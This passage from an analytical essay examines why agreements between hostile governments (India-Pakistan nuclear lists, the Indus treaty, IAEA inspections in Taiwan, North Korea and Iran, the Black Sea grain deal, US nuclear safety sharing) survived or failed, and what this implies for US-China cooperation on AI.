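Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 made Pakistan fear an Indian strike on its own nuclear plants. In 1983 its chief nuclear scientist told his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond by hitting nuclear facilities in Mumbai. Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, and Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's president, promised publicly in December 1985 that neither country would attack the other's nuclear sites, but the two governments needed three rounds of talks to put the promise in writing. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) finds that the main obstacle was Pakistan's wish for a clause on regular contacts. India suspected that contacts would lead to inspections, and Pakistan gave way.

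The foreign secretaries of India and Pakistan signed the agreement in Islamabad on 31 December 1988. The full text, in the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time*, has three short articles. The first bars each country from attacking the other's nuclear sites or helping anyone else to do so. The second requires each to give the other the latitude and longitude of its sites every 1 January. The third covers ratification. The agreement does not provide for inspections or scheduled meetings.

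The lists reveal very little. Mehmood argues that each government may leave out sites it wants to hide. The only published lists, from 1999, give positions in degrees and minutes without seconds, and Mehmood estimates that a site could be up to 6 km from the point given.

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every year since 1992, including in January 2002, when their armies faced each other on the border after an attack on India's parliament. The hardest test was the fighting of May 2025, which killed about 70 people. Both sides launched missiles deep into the other's territory for the first time since they became nuclear powers, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025). Rumours spread that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear store at Kirana Hills, but India's air force denied it. The International Atomic Energy Agency found no radiation leak, according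 to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025). On 1 January 2026 officials exchanged the lists in both capitals, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counts it as the 35th exchange in a row.

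The agreement's record is better evidence that it lasts than that it has prevented an attack. NTI's *Risky Business* credits it with keeping nuclear sites out of the 2025 fighting. That is possible, but both governments already had strong reasons to leave those sites alone, since a strike could have spread radiation or provoked nuclear retaliation. Mehmood thinks commanders use the lists to mark places their weapons must avoid, but this is a presumption because war plans are secret.

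India and Pakistan have never expanded their agreement. India proposed in 1994 and again in 1998 that both countries also promise not to target cities and economic centres. Pakistan refused unless India pulled back troops and weapons, because Pakistan's conventional forces are weaker and it relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter an invasion. Mehmood would rather keep the text as it is and add a separate ban on cyberattacks against nuclear sites.

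### The Indus in the same crisis

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, and Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, signed the Indus Waters Treaty in September 1960, after nine years of negotiations mediated by the World Bank. India received the three eastern rivers of the Indus system and Pakistan the three western ones, apart from limited Indian uses such as hydroelectric plants. The two countries exchange daily flow records, usually monthly, and each appoints a commissioner, who must meet the other at least once a year. A neutral expert or a court of arbitration can settle disputes.

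The Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan survived the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999, but it was in trouble well before 2025. India delayed a commissioners' meeting after an attack on its soldiers in 2016, and from 2023 it pressed for new terms.

On 23 April 2025, the day after the attack in Kashmir that led to the May fighting, India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied any part in the attack and replied that the treaty has no provision for one side to suspend it. This was linkage, because India's condition had nothing to do with water. India did not resume the treaty after the ceasefire of 10 May, and its home minister, Amit Shah, said in June that it would never be restored.

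India and Pakistan treated the two agreements differently during the same crisis. India lies upstream, and about 80% of Pakistan's irrigated farmland depends on the Indus system. India lacks the reservoirs to hold back the western rivers, but it could withhold flow data and run its dams without notice, and Pakistan could not respond in kind. If India had stopped sharing its lists of nuclear facilities, Pakistan would have stopped too, and neither would have gained anything.

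India continued to give some warnings. In August 2025, when floods threatened the Pakistani side, its embassy in Islamabad passed on an alert that would normally have gone through the commissioners. India described the alert as humanitarian and did not treat it as a return to the treaty.

### Israelis and Jordanians at the Yarmouk

Israel and Jordan were formally at war from 1948 until their peace treaty of October 1994, and for most of that time they had no open official relations. They shared the Yarmouk, a tributary of the Jordan River that supplies Jordan's main irrigation canal. Water officials from both sides met near where the two rivers join, at first under the auspices of United Nations truce observers, in what became known as the "picnic table" talks. By most accounts they met as often as every two weeks in the dry season. They compared flow measurements, agreed how to divide the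 summer water, and arranged to clear the silt that blocked the canal's intake.

Nobody signed anything, so neither government had to take a position on the other's legitimacy. The starting point was the water shares that an American envoy, Eric Johnston, had negotiated in the 1950s. The Arab League never approved them, but both countries broadly used them.

The arrangement did not always protect the canal. In 1969 Israel bombed it in retaliation for Palestinian attacks from Jordan, and Jordan could repair it only after secret talks that the United States mediated. From the late 1970s contact became steadier and continued through Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982 and the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987.

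Lowi's argument fits larger projects better. Jordan and Syria wanted a dam on the Yarmouk, but the World Bank would not pay for it without Israel's consent, and American mediators failed to get it in the 1980s. The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan then set out water shares in detail and created a joint committee. The officials' long acquaintance probably made that easier, but so did King Hussein's secret contacts with Israeli leaders, which began in 1963. Jordan was less hostile to Israel than its official position suggested.

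### Two foundations across the Taiwan Strait

Beijing and Taipei would not sign agreements as governments, so each set up a body that was private in form. Taipei founded the Straits Exchange Foundation (SEF) in November 1990, and Beijing founded the Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits (ARATS) in December 1991. Both take instructions from their governments. Their heads sign the agreements, which refer to "the two sides" and leave the practical work to contacts appointed by each side's responsible agencies.

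The foundations signed their first agreements in Singapore in April 1993, on matters such as registered mail. Between 2008 and 2015, while Ma Ying-jeou of the Kuomintang was Taiwan's president, they signed 23 more, on flights, food safety, crime and other subjects. One of these, signed in October 2011, seven months after the Fukushima disaster, covered nuclear safety. Nuclear regulators on the two sides agreed to tell each other about accidents, share safety rules and operating experience, and hold regular working meetings. Both sides were at risk, because the mainland has reactors on the coast facing Taiwan, and Taiwan had its own reactors until it shut the last one in May 2025.

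Beijing has broken off the foundations' talks three times, each time over Taiwan's status rather than over mail, flights or reactors. In 1995 it objected to a visit to the United States by Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, and in 1999 to Lee's description of the cross-strait relationship as one between states. The latest break came in June 2016, a month after Tsai Ing-wen became president without endorsing the "1992 Consensus". This is an understanding that there is one China, though the Kuomintang adds that each side may interpret that in its own way.

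The agreements remain formally in force, and flights continued. But ARATS stopped answering SEF, and contact between the agencies shrank. Officials could still send a warning of a nuclear accident to the contacts named under the 2011 agreement, but they cannot easily rehearse a warning or update the procedure if they no longer meet.

Mitrany expected success in one field to create demand for more cooperation, but in Taiwan it also created resistance. Starting in March 2014, students occupied the legislature for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement that the foundations had signed the year before, and the agreement never took effect.

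### Why some lasted

| Arrangement | Scope | Who could sign | Cost of continuing | What broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Cuba, 1973 | Hijackers, and attacks on ships and aircraft | Foreign ministers, in notes passed through embassies acting for the other side | Cuba saw itself keeping a bargain that Washington did not | Cuba gave notice after the 1976 bombing |
| India–Pakistan, 1988 | Nuclear sites | Foreign secretaries | One vague list a year | Nothing so far |
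| Indus, 1960 | Six rivers, flow data, dam design | Heads of government, with the World Bank | India accepts limits on its upstream dams | India suspended it over terrorism in 2025 |
| Israel–Jordan, before 1994 | Summer flow of the Yarmouk | Nobody; water officials met | Quiet meetings and some water | Nothing; the peace treaty replaced it |
| China–Taiwan, 2011 | Nuclear safety and accident notices | Heads of SEF and ARATS | Beijing deals with a government that rejects its formula | Beijing cut contact over status in 2016 |

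All five arrangements did useful technical work while politics stayed hostile, which supports Mitrany's modest claim. They count against his larger claim, that the work would spread and soften the politics. The hijacking memorandum did not lead to normal relations, India and Pakistan never widened their promise, and Beijing did not let 23 agreements outweigh one disputed phrase.

Narrow scope does not explain why some arrangements lasted and others did not. The Stanley Center's paper attributes the nuclear agreement's survival largely to its narrow focus, but the hijacking memorandum and the 2011 nuclear safety agreement were also narrow.

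Whether an agreement survives is better explained by whether one government could hurt the other by stopping. Suppose a government loses 1 point by suspending an agreement and sees a 20% chance of winning a concession worth 10. The expected concession is worth 2 points, more than the loss, so it suspends. If the hazard is mutual and it would lose 8 points, it does better to carry on. India had little to lose by suspending the Indus treaty and could seriously threaten Pakistan by doing so. Castro faced few hijackings from Cuba by 1976, and he used the memorandum in the same way when he warned Washington to control the exiles. Beijing could withhold contact because Taipei wanted it more. Neither India nor Pakistan could put pressure on the other by withholding its list, and at the Yarmouk both sides needed a clear intake and an agreed flow.

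The agreements that lasted were also easy to maintain. Diplomats already posted in Delhi and Islamabad hand over an envelope on a fixed date, so there is no meeting for an angry minister to cancel. The Israeli and Jordanian officials met in secret, so nobody at home could demand that they stop. Agreements can survive publicity, though, since India and Pakistan announce their exchange every year.

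A promise between the United States and China to warn each other of AI accidents has a fair chance of lasting because the hazard is mutual. The two could also exchange lists of contact points for AI incidents through their embassies on a fixed date. A one-way supply of chips or safety tools would be more fragile, since the supplier could use it as leverage, as India did when it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty. Taiwan and China would need a different method for even the simplest exchange, because they have no embassies with each other, and Beijing can cut off contact through their semi-official foundations whenever it objects to Taiwan's president.

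Five chosen cases cannot prove a rule. They are well known partly because people signed something or later wrote about it, and they leave out hostile governments that tried to agree on a hazard and failed. They also differ in many ways besides leverage, including how much each side feared the other's weapons and whether a powerful outsider was paying. The Indus treaty fits the explanation offered here least well. India was also upstream in 1965, 1971 and 1999, yet it kept to the treaty each time. Anyone who had drawn up the same table in 2024 would have counted the treaty, then 64 years old, among the survivors and might have concluded that leverage hardly mattered.

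## Outside inspectors where status is disputed

Agreements on a shared hazard need little checking, but in the earlier example of a limit on AI training, a government gains by cheating unless the chance of catching it (*d*) times the penalty (*F*) exceeds 1 point. Governments that refuse to deal with each other can hardly send their own inspectors, so they have sometimes let a third party inspect instead. Outside inspectors can raise *d*, but other governments decide *F*, and most of these arrangements broke down over the penalty.

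### What inspectors count and who reads the results

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, has the longest experience with outside inspection. Its safeguards, which consist of inspections and accounting of nuclear material, begin when a government signs an agreement with the agency. The government then declares what it holds and lets inspectors compare the declaration with the material.

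Much of the work is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships out 50 kg, so it should hold 510 kg. If inspectors find 502 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for, which is the amount the agency treats as enough for one bomb. The operator has to explain the gap if the measurements are accurate to within 1 kg, but if they are accurate only to within 10 kg, the gap may be measurement error. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras, which show whether anyone moved material between visits.

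The findings go to the IAEA's director general and then to its 35-government Board of Governors. Article 5 of Iran's safeguards agreement generally bars the agency from giving other states what it learns, although it can tell the Board what the Board needs to know. A suspicious government gets an answer without contacting the government it suspects, and the suspected government does not have to open its plants to an enemy. The inspectors cannot punish anyone, but the Board can find a government in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

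### Taiwan after 1971

Taipei ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, promising not to build nuclear weapons. On 25 October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing. Taipei, Washington and the International Atomic Energy Agency signed a new safeguards agreement on 6 December, and three days later the agency's Board accepted Beijing as China's only representative.

The agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), covered reactors and fuel that the United States had supplied. The agency lists everything it safeguards in Taiwan and sends both governments a copy every year. The United States suspended its right to inspect the items on the list. If the agency can no longer vouch for an item, that item is removed from the list and the United States regains its right to inspect it. The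 Board handles breaches and must notify both governments of them.

Beijing wanted the inspections to stop, and Romania, which had proposed the December resolution, took up its case. Telegrams from Romania's embassy in Vienna show that the agency's staff resisted. Their lawyers held that agreements signed before the resolution stayed valid unless the Board decided otherwise (Wilson Center, *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*, 1972). By April 1972 the agency was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while keeping Beijing informed (Aninoiu, *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*, 1972). In September its director general, Sigvard Eklund, said he would feel obliged to send inspectors that autumn if neither the Board nor the agency's General Conference cancelled the agreements (Popescu, *Telegram from the Romanian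 Embassy in Vienna to Ion Voicu*, 1972).

Neither body did, and the agency scheduled an inspection for 23–25 October. Aninoiu reported that Canada, which was supplying Taiwan with a research reactor, had asked for it, although Canada had stopped recognising Taiwan's government when it recognised Beijing two years earlier. The inspectors found "nothing worrying", but the agency expected the reactor to produce 10–15 kg of plutonium a year within two or three years, according to the Wilson Center's *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (1972). Aninoiu wrote that in November Beijing told Canada it rejected any contact between the agency and Taiwan, including inspections.

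Nobody forced a vote on ending the inspections. Romania's diplomats preferred to wait until Beijing asked them to act, and Beijing, which had not joined the agency, seemed in no hurry. The inspections continued by default because ending them required a majority. But Taipei also needed a majority for anything new. It never got the standard safeguards agreement for NPT members because the Board would approve no further agreements with it, according to a declassified American paper at the National Security Archive.

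The inspections did not stop Taiwan from working towards a bomb. In January 1977 an American team and an IAEA inspector found signs of a hidden exit from the reactor's fuel pond, through which someone could have removed spent fuel to extract plutonium, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). The Board did not deal with this. Washington demanded that Taiwan redirect its research towards generating power, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave way in April. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* reports that American visitors saw signs of secret uranium enrichment the following year and that Washington protested again. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it depended on the United States for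 reactor fuel and for protection against Beijing.

Washington had ended its recognition of Taipei by then. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 kept earlier agreements in force under American law, including the 1971 agreement with the IAEA. But that agreement lasts only as long as the underlying US–Taiwan agreement on nuclear trade, which was due to expire in 2014. The 1971 text defines the trade agreement to include any "new superseding agreement". In December 2013 the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart in Washington, both formally unofficial, signed a replacement with no end date. To avoid asking the Board for a new text, they declared that the replacement met this definition. It took effect in June 2014, according to *Taiwan-U.S*, a page by Taiwan's regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission.

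The text that the White House sent to Congress refers throughout to "the authorities" on Taiwan and requires IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Taiwan and the United States treat every item as American-supplied, even if it came from Canada or France, so one old agreement covers the whole programme. If the IAEA stops inspecting, American officials can take over. Washington can also demand its material and equipment back after a serious breach.

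In March 1998, an IAEA official wrote to Taiwan's regulator proposing the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights meant to uncover undeclared activities. The regulator accepted by letter in June. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA* page describes routine and unannounced inspections, and a Taiwanese nuclear expert posted in Vienna as liaison since 1995. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements. A footnote to that number lists "Taiwan, China", followed by a disclaimer about the legal status of any territory.

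China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and has a seat on its Board, so Chinese officials receive the agency's yearly finding on whether Taiwan's nuclear material is still in peaceful use. That probably explains much of Beijing's tolerance of inspections in Taiwan. A Taiwanese bomb would threaten China more than any other country, and the inspections reassure Beijing without requiring it to talk to Taipei.

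### The freeze at Yongbyon

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors who took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear centre concluded that it had done so several times. When the Board demanded access to two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its working reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon. Jimmy Carter, the former president, flew to Pyongyang that June and brought back an offer to freeze the programme.

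The United States and North Korea, which had no diplomatic relations, signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its reactors within a month and let the IAEA monitor the freeze, according to the text in PA-X's *Agreed Framework*. In return it would get two light-water reactors totaling 2,000 megawatts, a type that is harder to use for making bomb material. Until the first reactor was ready, it would also receive 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year.

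According to KEDO, the freeze covered three facilities at Yongbyon (a working 5-megawatt reactor, a half-built 50-megawatt reactor and a partly complete plant for separating plutonium) and an unfinished 200-megawatt reactor at Taechon. By American estimates, the two unfinished reactors could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

Status complicated the supply of the new reactors. South Korea would pay for most of the work and its companies would build them, but the North did not want to accept a gift from Seoul. In March 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan therefore founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium based in New York. KEDO's supply contract with North Korea described the design as American in origin and did not mention that South Korean plants already used it. South Korean engineers then worked for years at Kumho,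 on the North's east coast, while the two governments were often not speaking.

The freeze held for eight years at the sites it covered. Inspectors lived near Yongbyon, checked seals and cameras, and watched an American team pack about 8,000 spent fuel rods into canisters. They could not determine how much plutonium North Korea had separated earlier, because it did not have to allow a full accounting until a later stage (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*). American intelligence believed that North Korea probably already had at least one weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

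Both sides fell behind on the bargain. Oil often arrived late, and the first concrete for the reactors, which had a target date of 2003, was not poured until August 2002. That October an American envoy, James Kelly, accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The Americans reported that North Korean officials had admitted it, but North Korea denied this. KEDO stopped the oil in November. In December North Korea announced that it would restart Yongbyon, removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, who left on the 31st. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. KEDO abandoned the reactors in 2006, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October.

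Stopping the oil was a poor punishment, because North Korea lost some fuel but responded by taking back the 8,000 rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs. Critics of the decision argue that Washington should have kept the freeze and bargained over enrichment separately. Its defenders reply that rewarding a government that is already cheating invites more cheating. Later evidence gives some support to both sides. By 2007 American intelligence agencies were less confident that the North had been building a large enrichment plant, but in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. Given what Washington knew in 2002, keeping the inspectors at Yongbyon seems the better choice, since the plutonium was ready to use and an enrichment plant was probably years away.

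### The unsigned deal with Iran

On 14 July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, following the interim agreement that had begun with secret talks in Oman. Nobody signed the deal, and the State Department told Congress that it was a set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement. This let Barack Obama avoid a Senate vote on a treaty, which he would almost certainly have lost, and meant that neither the United States nor Iran had to sign a document with the other.

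About one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment removes the others. The Iran nuclear deal capped enrichment at 3.67% for 15 years, a level at which one atom in 27 is uranium-235. At 60% it is three in five, and at bomb grade about nine in ten. Most of the unwanted atoms are gone by the time uranium reaches 3.67%, so the deal also limited the quantity. Iran could keep up to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium in gas form and, for ten years, run up to 5,060 centrifuges. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

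Inspectors watched the enrichment plants, uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, so Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain to build a secret plant. If inspectors wanted to enter an undeclared site and Iran objected, the two sides had 14 days to agree. If they failed, a commission of the participants had seven days to decide, and Iran then had three days to comply. Five of the commission's eight votes were enough to approve a visit, so Iran, Russia and China could not block one even if they voted together.

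The agency reported to its Board and to the Security Council at the same time. Under Resolution 2231, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), it was to report at any time if it had reasonable grounds for concern. Under a procedure diplomats called "snapback", any participant could complain to the Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto, which usually blocks sanctions, would therefore have restored them.

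The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Donald Trump withdrew the United States anyway on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

Trump's decision weakened Iran's reason to comply in a way that better inspections could not repair. Suppose that cheating gains 1 point, the penalty is 5 points and inspectors catch nine cheats in ten. The average penalty for cheating is 4.5 points, which outweighs the gain. But if a government that keeps its promises has an 80% chance of suffering the same penalty, it loses 4 points on average. Cheating then adds only 0.5 points to the average penalty, so the government does better to cheat. Even perfect inspectors would only bring it to break-even. Complying is the better choice if (*d* − *f*)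 × *F* is greater than 1, where *d* is the chance of catching a cheat, *f* is the chance of punishing an honest government and *F* is the penalty.

After a year, Iran began to break the limits in stages. It exceeded the cap on its stock of enriched uranium in July 2019 and reached 60% enrichment in April 2021. It also ended the extra inspections and later removed cameras, but the IAEA could still count the main stock. In mid-2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its Board that Iran had over 400 kg of highly enriched uranium and that the IAEA could not give assurance that the programme was entirely peaceful. By the agency's standard, about 42 kg at 60% is enough for one bomb if enriched further.

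The Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors stopped work when the attacks began.

The United States had tried to use snapback in 2020, but most Council members refused to treat it as a participant in a deal it had left. Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, and they triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Russia and China failed to win a delay, and the sanctions returned a month later. Snapback prevented the two countries from vetoing the sanctions' return, but it could not make them enforce sanctions they refused to recognise.

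Iran and the IAEA agreed on 9 September 2025 to resume inspections, and by November inspectors were back at many undamaged sites, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). Almost all inspections stopped after the war of February 2026. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). They have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, and nobody outside Iran can account for the highly enriched uranium.

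Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections were impossible in the present security situation, according to News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* (2026). Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible blamed the victim instead of the attacker, state-run Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported. Iran still owes the agency access under the NPT. But Iranian officials have also accused the agency of helping its attackers, and any government that expects more bombing has a reason to keep the location of its uranium secret.

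### Joint ship inspections in Istanbul

Russia's invasion of February 2022 blocked Ukraine's Black Sea ports. On 22 July, Russia and Ukraine made separate agreements with Turkey and the United Nations to let grain ships through. Ukraine feared that Russia would use a channel cleared of mines to attack Odesa, and Russia feared that ships would return with weapons.

The inspectors checked for what each side feared. All four parties staffed a Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul, which opened on 27 July. Ships followed an agreed corridor, and teams with members from each party boarded them near the Bosphorus, so Russian and Ukrainian officers inspected the same ships while their armies fought. The teams searched inbound ships for weapons and checked that outbound ships carried only approved cargo and crew.

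The centre authorised 36 ship movements in the first half of August 2022, including 21 departures carrying 563,317 tons of food (Cyprus Shipping News, *Black Sea Grain Initiative Joint Coordination Centre Progress report 1-15 August*, 2022). By mid-July 2023, ships had made 1,003 voyages from three ports, carrying 32.8 million tons (United Nations, *Operational update from the Office of the UN Coordinator*, 2023). The food went to 45 countries (UN News, *One year of the Black Sea Initiative*, 2023).

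The centre's records also helped answer a Russian accusation. On 29 October 2022, drones attacked Russia's fleet at Sevastopol. Russia suspended its part in the deal and suggested that a grain ship might have launched one of the drones. The UN replied that no ship had been in the corridor that night. Turkish and UN teams kept inspecting ships without the Russians, and Russia returned four days later, after Ukraine promised in writing not to use the corridor for attacks.

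But Russia could use the inspections to slow traffic, because ships needed every party's approval. Teams completed 10.7 inspections a day at the October 2022 peak but none on 7 and 8 May 2023, when 62 ships were waiting to go to Ukraine and about 26 loaded ones were waiting in Turkish waters, Ship Technology reported. At October's pace, the teams could have inspected all these ships in just over a week. After 27 June, the parties approved no new ships.

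Russia's complaint was about a separate UN promise to help Russian food and fertiliser reach world markets. Moscow wanted its agricultural bank reconnected to the SWIFT payments network, from which the EU had removed it. Russia let the deal lapse on 17 July 2023 and then bombed the ports. That August, Ukraine opened its own route along the western coast of the Black Sea. Exports recovered without inspections or Russian consent, largely because Ukrainian missiles and sea drones had driven the Russian fleet away from that part of the sea.

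### Why catching a breach is not enough

| | Taiwan | North Korea, 1994–2002 | Iran, from 2015 | Black Sea, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who let inspectors in | Taipei, with Washington | North Korea, in return for oil and reactors | Iran, in return for sanctions relief | Russia and Ukraine, separately |
| What they counted | All nuclear material | Seals, fuel and activity at frozen sites | Uranium, centrifuges and mines | Ships, cargo and crews |
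| Who saw the results | IAEA Board and Washington | IAEA Board | IAEA Board and Security Council | All four parties |
| Who could punish | Washington | Washington and its KEDO partners | Any participant, through snapback or its own sanctions | Either side, by stopping ships |
| Outcome | Inspections continue | Inspectors expelled | Almost no access | Russia withdrew |

Inspectors mostly did the job governments gave them. They caught North Korea's false declaration in 1992 and measured Iran's growing stock until the bombing. They did much worse at undeclared sites. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the United States, Britain and France exposed a second one at Fordow in 2009. Taiwan's programme ended only because of an informer. *d* is therefore two numbers, one for declared sites, which can be close to 1, and a much lower one for hidden sites,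 which is the one a government planning to cheat will consider.

Iran and North Korea stopped cooperating after they were penalized, not because inspectors had missed something. The United States punished Iran even though inspectors had found it compliant. A justified complaint about North Korea's enrichment led to a penalty that ended inspections of its plutonium. The 2025 air strikes on Iran did more physical damage than sanctions could have done, but afterward the agency no longer knew where Iran's uranium was.

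Taiwan is the exception because Washington supplied its fuel and Taiwan had no alternative, so Washington could threaten a great deal without putting the inspections at risk. Taiwan is therefore a poor model for two equal rivals, such as the United States and China, if they ever let outsiders inspect AI data centres or chips. Neither depends on the other for its security, and each would have to supply its own *F*.

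Taiwan also did not need Beijing's goodwill once the agreement was in place, because the agency could continue its work unless a majority told it to stop. But in Istanbul, one party could halt inspections by declining to approve the next ship.

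## Sharing safety technology with a rival

A government that fears accidents with a rival's weapons can offer the rival technology to prevent them. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies four American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology. The United States shared it with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and with Russia after the Cold War, but withheld it from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after its 1998 nuclear tests.

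### Simple locks and complicated ones

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. It keeps the arming circuit disconnected until someone enters the right code, so a thief or an officer acting without orders cannot set the weapon off. The American version came about partly because of Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who toured NATO bases in 1960 and found a lone American sentry guarding an ally's aircraft loaded with American bombs. In June 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

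Early locks on nuclear weapons used four-digit codes. A thief trying one of the 10,000 combinations every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Later designs disabled the weapon after a few wrong guesses, and engineers moved the lock deep inside the warhead so that nobody could bypass it without wrecking the bomb.

Ding argues that a device's complexity determines how a government can share it. If the device is simple, the giver can explain that it exists and roughly what it does, and the rival's engineers can build their own without seeing anyone's weapon. A complex device also requires know-how that engineers seldom write down, such as which parts fail in a fire. They pass it on by meeting regularly and asking each other questions, and any answer can reveal a weakness in someone's arsenal. Ding therefore expects governments to share complex devices only when the engineers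 on both sides already trust each other not to expose what they learn.

In the Soviet case, from 1961 to 1963, Kennedy's officials wanted Moscow to have locks on its nuclear weapons because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a speech at the University of Michigan. American and Soviet weapons designers had almost no contact, but they did not need any because the United States only had to share the idea.

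The United States shared know-how with Russia from 1994 to 2007. American and Soviet scientists had jointly measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, and the directors of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits in February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on keeping warheads safe and secure.

According to a 2007 New York Times report, the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, paying for equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but American officials debated sharing permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, and decided against it.

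China had asked for the locks long before 1990, when Ding's case begins. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that Chinese specialists requested them when Agnew visited their test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s. The US energy department refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The legal argument was also doubtful, because the treaty bars helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but it counts any state that tested before 1967 as a nuclear power, and China had tested in 1964.

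| Recipient | Technology | Contact between weapons experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple | Almost none | Shared |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Growing, but limited by Washington | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Little | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Close | Shared |

### What the four cases can show

In all four cases the United States was the giver, and its motive was fear of an accident or an unauthorised launch. Russia and China are the most useful pair to compare because both were nuclear rivals of the United States, the treaty recognised both as nuclear powers, and the Clinton administration dealt with both. The comparison rules out several explanations, including a general American refusal to help rivals and a legal bar on helping any nuclear state.

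Fear may explain why Washington did more to secure Russia's arsenal than China's. Russia had thousands of warheads, unpaid guards and a collapsing economy, and Washington would probably have made the greater effort there even if American and Russian scientists had never met. The Soviet case also differs from the others in both date and technology, and no case combines a simple device with close contact between scientists.

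Another problem for Ding's argument is that governments decide how much contact their scientists may have. If Washington let its laboratories talk to Russian ones because it wanted to help Russia, the contact was partly a result of the decision that Ding uses it to explain. Hecker's account of China gives some support to this reading. By 1994 Los Alamos had known Chinese weapons scientists for over a decade, and those scientists told Hecker that they wanted to work on weapons safety, but the State Department confined the first cooperation to nonproliferation and safeguards. Ding still seems right that sharing complex technology needs trusted contact, but the contact was not sufficient without a government willing to use it.

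### Objections from givers and recipients

Some officials feared that help would reward proliferation. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and an offer of locks soon afterward might have led other governments to expect American technical help if they tested too. This fear was weak, since no government is likely to build a bomb to get a better lock. The legal objection was stronger, because Pakistan, unlike China, did not count as a nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

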